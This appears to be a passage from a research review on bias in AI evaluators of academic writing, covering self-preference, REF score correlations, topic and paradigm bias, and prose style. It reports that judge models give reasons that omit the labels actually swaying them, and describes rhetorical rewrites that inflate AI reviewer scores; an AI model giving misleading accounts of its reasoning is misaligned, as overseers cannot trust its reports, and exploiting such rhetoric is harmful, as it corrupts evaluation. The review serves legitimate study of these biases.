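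Some researchers suggest that text with high perplexity may come from domains that the evaluator doesn't fully understand. Perplexity depends on content as well as conventions, so having few examples of a small field's prose in the training data doesn't by itself show that the prose will score badly. An ordinary report about an obscure beetle may be less predictable than an eccentric essay about Hamlet. Marking down the report for being unpredictable would be a mistake, but it wouldn't be imposing another field's norms.

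Perplexity also depends on the preceding text. A rhetorical question is much more surprising in a paper on bearing design than on page three of a philosophy paper. An evaluator that favors predictable text might therefore prefer philosophy papers that follow philosophy's own norms, in which case familiarity would protect a field's norms. Which effect is larger probably varies between fields, and the studies above don't measure it.

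Newer work has made familiarity look less important. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four well-known papers on self-preference and added a comparison they lacked. It tested how often judges that had answered a question badly would also vote for another model's equally bad answer, and found that they often did. The judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. If most of the effect was never a preference for the judge's own writing, there is much less for familiarity to explain.

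Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some of the apparent self-preference was real. They used tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion, and counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 passed 38 percent of its own failures and 2 percent of failures by other companies' models. Part of this gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but on tests that both GPT-5 and a strong rival had failed, GPT-5 was still at least five times as lenient towards itself as towards the rival.

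For nine open models, they also compared only the most predictable quarter of the texts. If familiarity fully explained the bias, it should have disappeared. It did on a test of following instructions, but on the coding problems the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models'. The bias depended more clearly on whether a judge recognized its own work. On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it didn't identify. Recognizing oneself has little to do with academic fields, so the more self-preference comes from recognition, the less we can infer from it about how an evaluator would treat a philosopher's writing.

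*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that familiarity was not a substantial cause of self-preference in its experiments. Labels naming a text's author changed the scores even when the text stayed the same. But in the familiarity experiment, judges evaluated what they had *selected*, with each model's own style removed. This makes it a good test of whether judges favor familiar choices, but it provides little evidence about whether they favor familiar prose.

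*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant test for writing norms because it uses translations, which are something like matched rewrites in that the content is meant to stay the same. It gave judges questions with a right and a wrong answer, in English and in professional translations into 14 other languages. Most judges favoured the English answer, at least when the question was in English. In one model built for judging in many languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its choices. When perplexity was equal, the model still favoured an English answer more if the rival answer was in Chinese. Familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, seems to have a modest influence and leaves much of the bias unexplained.

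### Checkable tasks

Developers like tasks where a program can check the answer. Code either passes its tests or fails, and developers can use the result to train an evaluator and to measure its accuracy. Pombal and colleagues studied coding for the same reason.

An evaluator that learned what good work looks like from code and mathematics may expect a definite answer in every field, and so mark a philosopher down for hedging. If its accuracy is checked only in fields with definite answers, nobody will notice the mistake.

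*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests how evaluators judge writing that has no serious errors. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product manuals. Language models wrote all of the texts. The researchers screened out those with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

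Standard reward models, which output a score without reasons, picked the annotators' choice 52.7 percent of the time on average. General models acting as judges picked it 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reward models reach 95 percent on the objective tasks in RewardBench, an older test in which the worse answer tends to have a factual error or some other definite fault.

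The researchers tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. The models' accuracy averaged about 65 percent over both languages, and the weakest scored 50.3 percent in Chinese. People often quote 81.8 percent as the accuracy of generative reward models, but that is one model's score in English.

The 52.7 percent has a problem as well. Two of the standard models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English scores to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, and in the eighth they differ by exactly one point. Two unrelated models, one nearly four times the size of the other, wouldn't do that by chance, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. Leaving out both rows raises the average to 54.7 percent, which doesn't change the picture. (AceMath was also built to judge mathematics, so nobody should expect much from it on poetry.)

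An evaluator that consistently applied the wrong norms would score well below 50 percent, because it would keep choosing the text that the annotators had rejected. Accuracy near 50 percent therefore isn't evidence of norm imposition. Some results well below 50 aren't visible in the averages. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0 percent on the 600 Chinese pairs, too low to be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7 percent in English.

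Many of the most extreme genre scores in *Beyond Correctness* rest on very few pairs, so the swings between those genres, which the paper emphasizes, are weak evidence of anything. AceMath's 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry matches 2 right out of 11, and nearly all the other models' scores in that genre also fit 11 pairs. Flipping a coin for each of 11 pairs would give a score at least that far from 50 percent about once in 15 attempts. English scriptwriting seems to have had 23 pairs.

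The larger genres are Chinese promotional writing, which includes advertisements and speeches, and Chinese fiction. The judges' percentages imply 118 pairs for the first and 172 for the second. This table averages the 14 judges' published scores.

| Genre | Language | Average accuracy | Judges above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional | English | 59.6% | 12 of 14 |
| Promotional | Chinese | 37.5% | 0 of 14 |
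| Fiction | English | 53.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Fiction | Chinese | 65.7% | 14 of 14 |

On Chinese promotional writing, every judge chose the rejected text more often than the preferred one. Nine of them scored below 40 percent, which a judge guessing at random would do less than 2 percent of the time. All of the judges did better than chance on Chinese fiction, so they can't simply be bad at Chinese. Eight of the 14 come from Chinese developers, which rules out the explanation that American companies built them.

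Norm imposition could produce this pattern if the judges applied a standard for advertising that Chinese readers don't share, but there are other possible explanations. The English and Chinese pairs contain different texts written for different prompts, and different annotators scored them, so perhaps the Chinese annotators had an unusual idea of a good advertisement. Length could also explain the pattern, because a judge that favored long texts would agree with the annotators more often in genres where they also preferred long texts. The pairs were supposed to be similar in length, yet preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, with a smaller gap in Chinese. Testing the judges on matched rewrites of the same advertisements would separate these explanations. The judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

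Zhou and colleagues found that judges lost accuracy when they worked in languages other than English. The loss was smallest in subjects like mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. The researchers attribute this difference to social and cultural content, which varies more between languages than algebra does. The difference doesn't show that evaluators are worst where answers are hard to check, because every question in the test had an answer key.

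There is good evidence that evaluators can be very good at finding checkable faults but poor at judging the quality of writing. This is mostly evidence that their judgments of quality are inaccurate. The further claim that they apply one field's norms to another depends on results like the one for Chinese advertisements, which nobody has yet explained.

### Contested words in rubrics

Even an evaluator with no stylistic preferences would have to interpret its rubric. Suppose a rubric gives ten points for "rigor". An engineer might look for tolerances and test conditions, while a historian might look at how the author handled unreliable sources. An evaluator that looks for test conditions in a history paper will take off points for their absence, even though it is following its instructions.

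*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the general problem, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion that people would normally have about it. One of the paper's examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. A judge model has to apply terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. It must pick one reading to produce a score, but the score looks like a neutral application of the rubric.

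A rubric's terms can be ambiguous or vague, and vagueness is harder to remove. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, but the rubric can say which meaning applies. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall, even though everyone knows what the word means. Similarly, if a rubric defined rigor as "engages with the main objections", the evaluator would still have to decide how many objections are enough, perhaps by the standards of a field that expects fewer.

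People often settle the meaning of contested words, as the economist on the funding panel did with "measure", but a colleague can object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when an institution settles a meaning, there is usually a known author and some way to appeal. A model applies its reading to every paper it scores, and no one in the process is likely to notice that other readings were possible.

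It isn't obvious which reading of "rigor" a model will pick. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had several judge models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its AI. On one principle, about benefit to humanity, the models disagreed in 85 percent of the scenarios. If models disagree similarly about "rigor", one evaluator might impose an engineer's reading and another a historian's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would worry more if the models agreed, because a reading they all shared would look like the only correct one.

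Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often a model interprets a word differently than a field does. Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders provides some indirect support, since rewording the English rubric changed which models graded most harshly. The explanation also predicts that errors will be concentrated in criteria with contested words, so an evaluator that misjudged a history paper's "rigor" should have no trouble with "gives the date of each source". None of the other three explanations clearly predicts this.

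The reasons an evaluator gives for a score can be wrong, so reading them, or asking the evaluator what it took "rigor" to mean, would be quicker but could mislead. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers or stories, and attached labels about where each had come from. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42 percent of the time when the dates were swapped. It explained its choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness. Neither model mentioned a label as a reason in any of the experiments.

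An evaluator that writes "lacks rigor" about a philosophy paper may therefore be reacting to the paper's rhetorical questions. Confirming this would require comparing its response to a matched rewrite without them.

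## Do AI scores match expert judgement equally well across fields and schools of thought?

An evaluator that learned its norms from science journals should agree with engineers more than with philosophers. Testing this requires expert scores from many fields on a single scale. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the only large source of such scores, so most of the evidence on agreement by field comes from British research. Mike Thelwall and his co-authors produced much of this evidence.

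### How the REF data work

For the 2021 exercise, 157 institutions submitted 185,594 pieces of research. About 900 academics and 220 people who use research spent a year scoring them for originality, significance and rigor, from one star (nationally recognized) to four stars (world-leading). They probably took care, because about £14 billion in funding depended on the results. The organizers then destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only the percentage of each department's work at each star level.

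Researchers therefore use a department's average in place of each article's own score, where "department" means everything a university submitted to one panel. The best and worst philosophy papers from one university get the same score.

This stand-in lowers the correlations, and it lowers some more than others. Even an evaluator that knew the true score of every article wouldn't correlate perfectly with the departmental averages, because articles from the same department differ. The highest correlation it could reach is:

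> ceiling = standard deviation of the departmental averages / standard deviation of all the article scores

Suppose that articles within a department typically vary by 0.6 stars in each of two fields, but departmental averages vary by 0.3 stars in one field and 0.15 in the other. The ceilings are then 0.45 and 0.24. If an AI's scores correlated at 0.5 with the true article scores in both fields, the measured correlations would be 0.22 and 0.12, and the AI would look nearly twice as good in the first field.

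*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) applied this method to 107,212 REF journal articles. Thelwall gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each article's title and abstract, with the REF's guidance as instructions, and averaged its scores over five attempts. In the panel for communication, media and library studies, these scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with departmental averages. In an earlier test in the same field, which used direct scores for 51 articles by one author, the correlation was 0.66. Part of that difference probably comes from using departmental averages instead of direct scores, and part from the 51 articles varying more in quality.

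Thelwall had seen the article scores before they were deleted, so he could calculate each panel's real ceiling. When he divided the AI's correlations by these ceilings, the result for one panel was above 1, which would be impossible if the AI were responding only to the quality of each article. Thelwall suggests that ChatGPT may be better at recognizing the kind of research that strong departments do than at telling their good articles from their weak ones.

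The departmental results are also online, and ChatGPT may have met them in training. This probably didn't matter much, because the input named no author or university, and connecting an article to its department's results would have meant combining a spreadsheet with a separate website. (OpenAI paid for most of the GPT-4o queries.)

### Agreement in the 34 panels

GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in every panel except classics, and significantly in 31 of the 34. Across all the articles, the correlation was 0.420, compared with 0.223 for citations adjusted for field and year.

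Physics is a different kind of exception, because it was the only panel in which citations did clearly better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's physics scores still correlated positively with the experts'. GPT-4o did better than early citation counts in 26 panels, and better than counts with nearly four more years to accumulate in 21. It was clearly ahead of citations in nine panels, including biology, psychology, engineering and business, but in none from the arts and humanities.

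The humanities results are based on few articles. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) breaks down a closely related set of REF articles by panel, with 14,660 in engineering but 393 in philosophy, 136 in theology and 55 in classics. A correlation calculated from 55 articles has a margin of error of about ±0.27, compared with ±0.10 for 393 articles and less than ±0.02 for engineering, so the classics result is nearly uninformative. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, had negative correlations in both classics and theology, but neither was statistically significant.

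The lowest figure for philosophy comes from an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024), which reported correlations from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Thelwall took up to 200 articles from each panel, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest. Leaving out the departments in between inflates correlations, so 0.78 isn't comparable with the 0.420 above. With 200 articles, any correlation within about 0.14 of zero could be due to chance, including philosophy's.

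Clinical medicine shows how misleading these small samples can be. It had the only negative correlation in the same study, at −0.12. The small sample had come from departments with unusual specialties, so the correlation became positive and significant once Thelwall and his colleagues scored nearly all of the panel's articles. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) also found that ChatGPT's scores rose with citations in every field, including medicine.

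The early study also found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to most health and physical sciences than to other fields. A university that used AI scores to compare a chemist with a historian might therefore favor the chemist unfairly. However, REF panels also differed in their average scores, so some of the gap may be deserved.

The final version of the large study, *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026), added GPT-5 mini, a newer model that agreed with the experts more strongly overall. At the level of whole departments, its scores matched expert judgement better than citations did in 31 of 34 panels, with correlations of up to 0.905. Averaging scores across a department's articles cancels many of the individual errors, so this figure is also not comparable with 0.420.

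The differences between fields don't seem unique to OpenAI's models. In a short comparison, Thelwall (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly worse than GPT-4o mini at predicting quality, and that its accuracy varied between disciplines in a similar way.

Another result also suggests that the humanities are harder for these models. Thelwall and Yang averaged the possible scores, weighted by how likely GPT-4o mini was to give each one, instead of using only the score it gave. If the model puts 90 percent on three stars and 10 percent on four, the article gets 3.1. This was the most accurate of the methods they compared in 24 panels, which contain 98 percent of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities panels. The model's uncertainty may carry less information about quality in those fields, or the samples may be so small that luck largely determines which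 method does best in each panel.

AI scores appear to match expert judgement less closely in at least some of the humanities. The AI may be applying another field's norms, but humanities abstracts may also contain less information about the work, or humanities experts may agree less with each other.

### Abstracts that say less

The abstract of a drug trial normally gives the design, the number of patients and the result, but the abstract of a philosophy paper may give only the thesis, not the argument that the panel judged. An AI that reads only abstracts would then agree less with philosophers even if it shared all their norms. The abstract's prose could also affect the AI's scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reports that abstracts in more complex language got higher scores in several biomedical and technical subjects.

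In the test on 51 articles, ChatGPT's scores were slightly worse with the full text than with only the title and abstract. Thelwall concludes that the model is guessing at quality from the abstract rather than measuring it. The test covered one author's articles in one field, so it can't show whether full text would help more in philosophy.

Research environment statements, in which departments describe their strategy, staff, income and facilities, offer a better test. The REF panels scored them for 15 percent of the overall result. The AI can read the whole statement, and its score can be compared with the published score for that department's environment instead of an average. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini's scores for 1,872 statements with the panels' scores. The correlation was 0.71 in medicine and the life sciences,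 about 0.70 in both the physical and social sciences, and 0.63 in the arts and humanities.

Kousha and colleagues suggest that the humanities figure is lower because humanities statements rely more on narrative and less on numbers, especially for funding. They add that large grants in the sciences more often pay for equipment and support staff, which improve the environment directly. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is small, and the results for individual subjects don't fit the explanation well. This table compares those subject results with GPT-4o mini's results on articles.

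| Subject | Correlation on articles | Correlation on environment statements |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Theology | negative, not significant | 0.76 |
| Philosophy | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Classics | negative, not significant | not significant |
| Clinical medicine | −0.12 | 0.30, not significant |

(The article figures for theology and classics come from the large study, and the other three from the small samples.)

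Sociology had the highest correlation on the statements, at 0.79, and theology's was higher than engineering's. Both should have been lower if the model were bad at judging narrative evidence in general. The low correlations for modern languages (0.38) and anthropology (0.41) do fit that explanation. Most subjects had only a few dozen statements at most (classics had 17, clinical medicine 31), so these figures are rough.

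In clinical medicine, GPT-4o mini scored departments too generously. It gave 23 of the 31 departments the top score, whereas the panel gave it to four. Medical departments have very large research incomes, so nearly all of them look excellent next to a history department. The panel compared them with each other, but the model read each statement separately, with no standard for what was normal in medicine. ChatGPT was just as generous with impact case studies, in which departments describe the benefits of their research outside academia. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) reports that, when given the full text, it awarded 99 percent of them four stars on all five attempts, although the institutions' average was 3.24.

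The lack of a field-specific standard could also lower the scores of a poorer field. Kousha and colleagues looked at 29 statements from communication, media and library studies to which GPT-5 had given 3.5 stars or less. It cited low research income as a weakness in every one. It called £1.1 million "modest for a unit of this size and ambition", which the researchers regard as arguable. If GPT-5 was comparing these incomes with those of a laboratory science, it was imposing another field's norm, although the norm concerns money rather than writing.

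Two facts count against that reading. GPT-5's scores in this subject had a correlation of 0.82 with the panel's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o mini's. And in the previous REF, departments with more research income per person tended to get higher environment scores in 31 of 36 subjects, so human panels seem to care about income too. The experiments with false date labels also showed that the models' stated reasons may not be the real ones.

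The results for these statements make the "abstracts" explanation more credible. With the whole document and a direct score, the model agreed with experts nearly as closely in the humanities as in medicine. But a department's account of its facilities is much easier to judge than an article's argument, so this result doesn't establish how the model would judge a complete philosophy paper.

### Experts who disagree with each other

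Meadows and Billington's figures for physics and history examiners suggested that disagreement between experts could explain large differences between fields. A study of grant applications from September 2026 makes it possible to check this.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained 2,267 proposals from four UK funding calls, two in engineering and the physical sciences and two in the social sciences. Six models that could run inside a secure system scored two sections of each proposal. The most accurate model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the expert reviewers more in engineering and the physical sciences than in the social sciences, where the reviewers also agreed less with each other.

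The last column is the AI's correlation divided by the ceiling described earlier, which is the square root of the correlation between reviewers. These values are not in the study but follow from its figures.

| Funding call | Reviewers with each other | AI with single reviewers | AI's correlation divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and physical sciences, first | 0.242 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
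| Engineering and physical sciences, second | 0.301 | 0.198 | 0.36 |
| Social sciences, first | 0.192 | 0.170 | 0.39 |
| Social sciences, second | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.37 |

The difference between the fields disappears. Allowing for how much the reviewers disagreed, Gemma was about equally good, or equally mediocre, in both.

The result is less clear for the panel members who scored the shortlisted proposals later. The same calculation gives 0.25 and 0.28 for the engineering and physical science calls, but 0.16 and 0.23 for the social science ones. Panel members had read the reviewers' comments before scoring, which could make them agree with each other for reasons other than proposal quality, and the correction doesn't allow for that. Their scores in one of the social science calls also fell within a very narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect. With only four calls and wide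 margins of error, the panel results don't show whether the fields really differ.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for the REF because the organizers destroyed the individual scores. Thelwall's ceilings allow for the use of departmental averages, but not for error in the panels' own scores. Correcting for that error would require knowing how often two philosophers on a panel gave the same article different scores. If philosophers disagree as much as the history examiners did, their disagreement could explain much of the low agreement between AI and expert scores in philosophy.

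### Favored topics

An evaluator might also favour some kinds of research over others. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) looked for such preferences in 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals published by MDPI. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B each scored every article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text.

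Thelwall divided the articles at the median score and tested whether each word in the titles and abstracts appeared more often in one half. Testing thousands of words produces some false positives, so he applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each word. These are some of the differences for GPT-OSS-120B when it was given titles and abstracts.

| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
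|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Articles that mentioned viruses, genes or cells tended to get high scores, and those that mentioned patients, questionnaires or students tended to get low ones. Gemma's scores followed much the same pattern. Some of this could be due to the journals. If *Viruses* were more selective than *Healthcare*, for example, articles about viruses would deserve higher scores. But many of the differences also appeared within single journals. The word "patients" was associated with lower scores in six of the 15 journals, "students" in three and "questionnaire" in two.

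The words "qualitative", "interviews", "semi-structured" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, though each in only one journal. Human experts appear to have been harsher on qualitative research, which tended to get lower scores from the panels in an earlier analysis of 122,331 REF articles that Thelwall cites. He leaves open whether that was prejudice. The AI result is weak evidence because scores within a journal are relative, so an interview study may look good simply because it appears beside many small questionnaire studies. Still, the result gives no support to the idea that these models mark down work simply for being qualitative.

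The two models also disagreed systematically. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses, and Gemma to research on machine learning. They can't both match the experts, so at least one is biased by topic. The kinds of article each model scored highly also changed with the input. For example, articles that mentioned patients scored relatively lower when the models read the full text. An article's quality is the same whichever version the model reads, so at least one kind of input must produce biased scores.

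The study can't show the size or direction of the biases, because it has no expert scores for these articles. REF panels also tended to give lower scores to survey research, education research and clinical studies of patients, so an AI that did the same might be reproducing the experts' judgment, including any prejudice in it.

Clinical medicine is the only field where Thelwall can compare such a preference with an expert baseline, and only through departmental averages. Relative to those averages, GPT-4o mini scored theoretical biology, such as genetics, higher than clinical studies of patients. Thelwall's tentative explanation is that biologists state openly what is new in their work, whereas health research is often deliberately conservative and is valuable because it is reliable and benefits patients. Since the REF guidance includes originality as well as rigor and significance, a careful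 trial could lose points for lacking originality even if researchers in its field don't much want it.

That would be close to norm imposition, working through the word "originality" as ambiguity collapse predicts. But the subject itself might be the cause. A matched rewrite of a clinical abstract that presented the same trial as a novel contribution would help separate the two explanations. If the AI's score rose and the clinicians' didn't, the AI would be giving the claim of novelty more weight than the field does.

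### Interpretive work

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can tell a good interpretation from a bad one, which counting words like "interviews" doesn't show. The study used interviews with eight mathematics teachers. For each of 712 excerpts, five models each wrote one sentence interpreting what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored all 3,560 sentences, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

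The AI judge's scores reflected the broad differences in how people rated the five models. On single excerpts, however, its scores for faithfulness and correctness often differed from theirs, particularly where the interpretation was nuanced or went beyond the literal words. Han and colleagues conclude that such a judge could help to eliminate weak models but shouldn't replace human raters.

The judge seems to have held interpretation to a standard of literal accuracy. The emphasis on checkable tasks might produce this kind of error, but so might the judge's rubric, which defined "correctness" as whether a response was factually and logically correct. The human raters instead scored how well the response captured the speaker's intended meaning and preserved nuance. A person who followed the judge's definition might have made the same mistakes. The study therefore shows that a general-purpose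 rubric can be wrong for interpretive work, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

### Rival schools of sociology

Sociologists disagree about what good research is. Positivists hold that the social world has regularities that science can measure objectively. Interpretivists hold that no neutral standpoint exists and that researchers have to study how people create meaning in everyday life. An AI evaluator biased toward one school could do harm within the field, even if its average score for sociology were right.

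In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026) tested whether instructions could make ChatGPT favour one school of thought over another. For their first study, they asked GPT-5 to name pairs of schools whose followers would consider each other's work worthless. It listed eight pairs, including Marxist versus cultural sociology and rational choice versus interpretive sociology. It also wrote the database searches that found articles from each school, up to 100 per school and 1,490 in all.

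GPT-4o mini then scored every article from its title and abstract under five prompts, all based on the REF's guidance for social science. The neutral prompt only asked for a score. Two others told the model that it was a follower of the article's own school, and one of these added that it opposed the rival school. The last two told the model that it was a follower of the rival school, and one of these added that it opposed the article's school. The model scored each article five times under each prompt.

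Telling the model to follow an article's own school raised the score only slightly above the neutral prompt's score. Telling it to follow the rival school lowered the score by more, especially when the prompt also told it to oppose the article's school. That last prompt produced the lowest average for 14 of the 16 schools. The exceptions were Marxist sociology and materialist feminism, which scored marginally lower when the model was told to follow the article's own school and oppose the rival one.

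That oddity was part of a wider pattern. Across all the articles, telling the model to oppose the rival school also lowered its scores for its own school. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the samples may have contained articles from the wrong school, or that the model scored more cautiously when given something to oppose. If the second explanation is right, some of the penalty for rival work came from harsher scoring overall.

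When Thelwall checked 200 of the first study's articles without seeing their labels, only 66 percent belonged to the school they had been assigned to, and nearly a quarter belonged to its rival. For the second study, the researchers redefined the schools using the sociological literature, reduced the number of rival pairs to five and rewrote the searches by hand. This gave 3,940 articles, and in a new sample of 200, 87 percent belonged to their assigned school.

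The later study also used subtler prompts, which described a view without naming the school, such as "You believe that the social world is governed by discoverable regularities". The more partisan versions told the model to "attach less value" to the other view, whereas the first study had told it to oppose a school. Even so, in seven cases out of ten, the model gave its lowest average score when prompted as a partisan of the rival view, and in six of those seven that score was clearly below the neutral and sympathetic scores.

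Scores fell by far the most when the model judged interpretivist articles from a positivist stance. Thelwall and colleagues think the model may have picked up how real positivists regard such work. Telling the model to believe in critical data studies, which examines the values hidden in data and algorithms, lowered scores for computational sociology much less than telling it to value computational sociology less. Scores for Marxist and materialist feminist articles did not fall when the model took the competing, more cultural view, perhaps because cultural sociologists still accept material explanations.

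These experiments show that an AI evaluator can impose one school's standards on another when its instructions tell it to. The neutral prompt is a better guide to its default behavior, and with that prompt the AI mostly gave rival schools similar scores in the first study. This is mildly reassuring, but the mislabeled articles would have hidden much of any real gap. With 66 percent of articles in the right group and about 24 percent in the opposite one, a true difference between two schools would shrink by more than half. The researchers also didn't have sociologists' scores for the articles. If experts had thought the interpretivist articles better on average, equal scores would mean the AI underrated them. GPT-4o mini was also the only model used for scoring, and a larger one might respond differently.

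The reports GPT-4o mini wrote to explain its scores are a further reason for concern. It sometimes praised an article for fitting a named school, but Thelwall and colleagues found no report that gave an article's school as the reason for a low score. One report included the criticism that an article's rigor was moderate "without clear evidence of robust methodology or comprehensive empirical analysis". A positivist might well say this about interpretive work, but a neutral reviewer might also say it about a weak paper. The article's author could not tell from the report that someone had told the model to take the rival view.

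## Which habits of academic prose do AI evaluators reward?

ChatGPT agrees less closely with expert scores in some of the humanities, perhaps because it and the experts respond differently to how papers are written. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for such differences using the abstracts of 99,277 REF articles. They averaged scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini and correlated the averages with features of the prose, such as sentence length. They then correlated the same features with departmental average scores, as a stand-in for the experts' scores.

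### Difficult prose

Their main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

> grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In the Flesch-Kincaid formula, adding 0.1 syllables per word raises the grade level about as much as adding three words per sentence. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so *mitochondria* and *unquestionably*, which both have five syllables, count equally.

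In an earlier version of the study, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, abstracts that were harder to read tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT in 23 of the 34 subjects and lower scores in one. Experts tended to give these abstracts higher scores in only nine subjects and lower scores in six, including politics, education and several humanities.

Experts tended to give slightly lower scores to more difficult writing, with correlations of −0.163 in modern languages, −0.112 in philosophy and −0.109 in English. ChatGPT, by contrast, tended to give higher scores to writing with more syllables per word, with correlations of 0.211 in philosophy and 0.145 in English. Its scores had almost no correlation with sentence length in English and modern languages, where the experts' correlations were −0.135 and −0.198.

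The humanities experts here seem to have preferred plainer abstracts, and ChatGPT more elaborate ones. One might fear nearly the opposite, that an evaluator trained to like plain scientific prose would mark down humanists for long words.

The expert figures are unreliable because departmental averages shrink correlations and the philosophy result depends on only a few dozen departments. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that the averaging may explain the difference between ChatGPT and the experts in some subjects. Shrinkage alone can't turn a positive correlation negative, so the six subjects where the experts' correlations had the opposite sign are better evidence of a difference than the contrast between 23 and nine.

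For the health and life sciences, the researchers also had scores for individual articles. These were Thelwall's estimates for 500 articles in each of six subjects, so they are one data scientist's opinion, not a baseline set by clinicians. In clinical medicine, difficulty correlated at 0.329 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.124 with Thelwall's. In public health, the figures were 0.218 and 0.037. (Two of the study's tables seem to have their headings swapped, but its text has them right.) Across the six subjects, the correlations averaged about 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.09 for Thelwall.

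Random error in Thelwall's scores would weaken their correlation with difficulty. For error to explain the whole gap, his scores would have to correlate at only about 0.13 with those of a second, equally good scorer. The grant reviewers in the previous section agreed with each other at 0.19 to 0.30, so error could plausibly explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Citations provide another comparison that doesn't depend on departmental averages. In several biomedical and technical subjects where ChatGPT's scores clearly rose with difficulty, citation counts were more weakly related to difficulty and usually fell as difficulty rose.

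Kousha and Thelwall offer three explanations for ChatGPT's apparent preference for complex language. It may have been trained on many poor manuscripts by hopeful authors and learned to associate plain grammar with weak research. It may have picked up the preference from texts written when readers admired elaborate prose. Or it may have learned that complex language impresses people outside universities. The study is correlational and doesn't test these explanations, but all three imply that making a paper's language more complex should raise its score.

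For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one feature throughout the paper, and the models were told to preserve the methods and findings. Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites out of 10. The table shows the average change in rating from the original.

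| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical style | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

For some features, scores rose whether the rewriting increased or reduced the feature, perhaps because it also tidied the prose. The last column removes that effect, so it is the better estimate of a style weight. The estimate for complex language is close to zero.

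This is a serious problem for all three explanations, but it doesn't refute them, because the experiment used full papers in a single field, with mostly different models, and the two rewriters may have changed the vocabulary only mildly. Still, it is a reason to look for something else that goes along with difficult abstracts.

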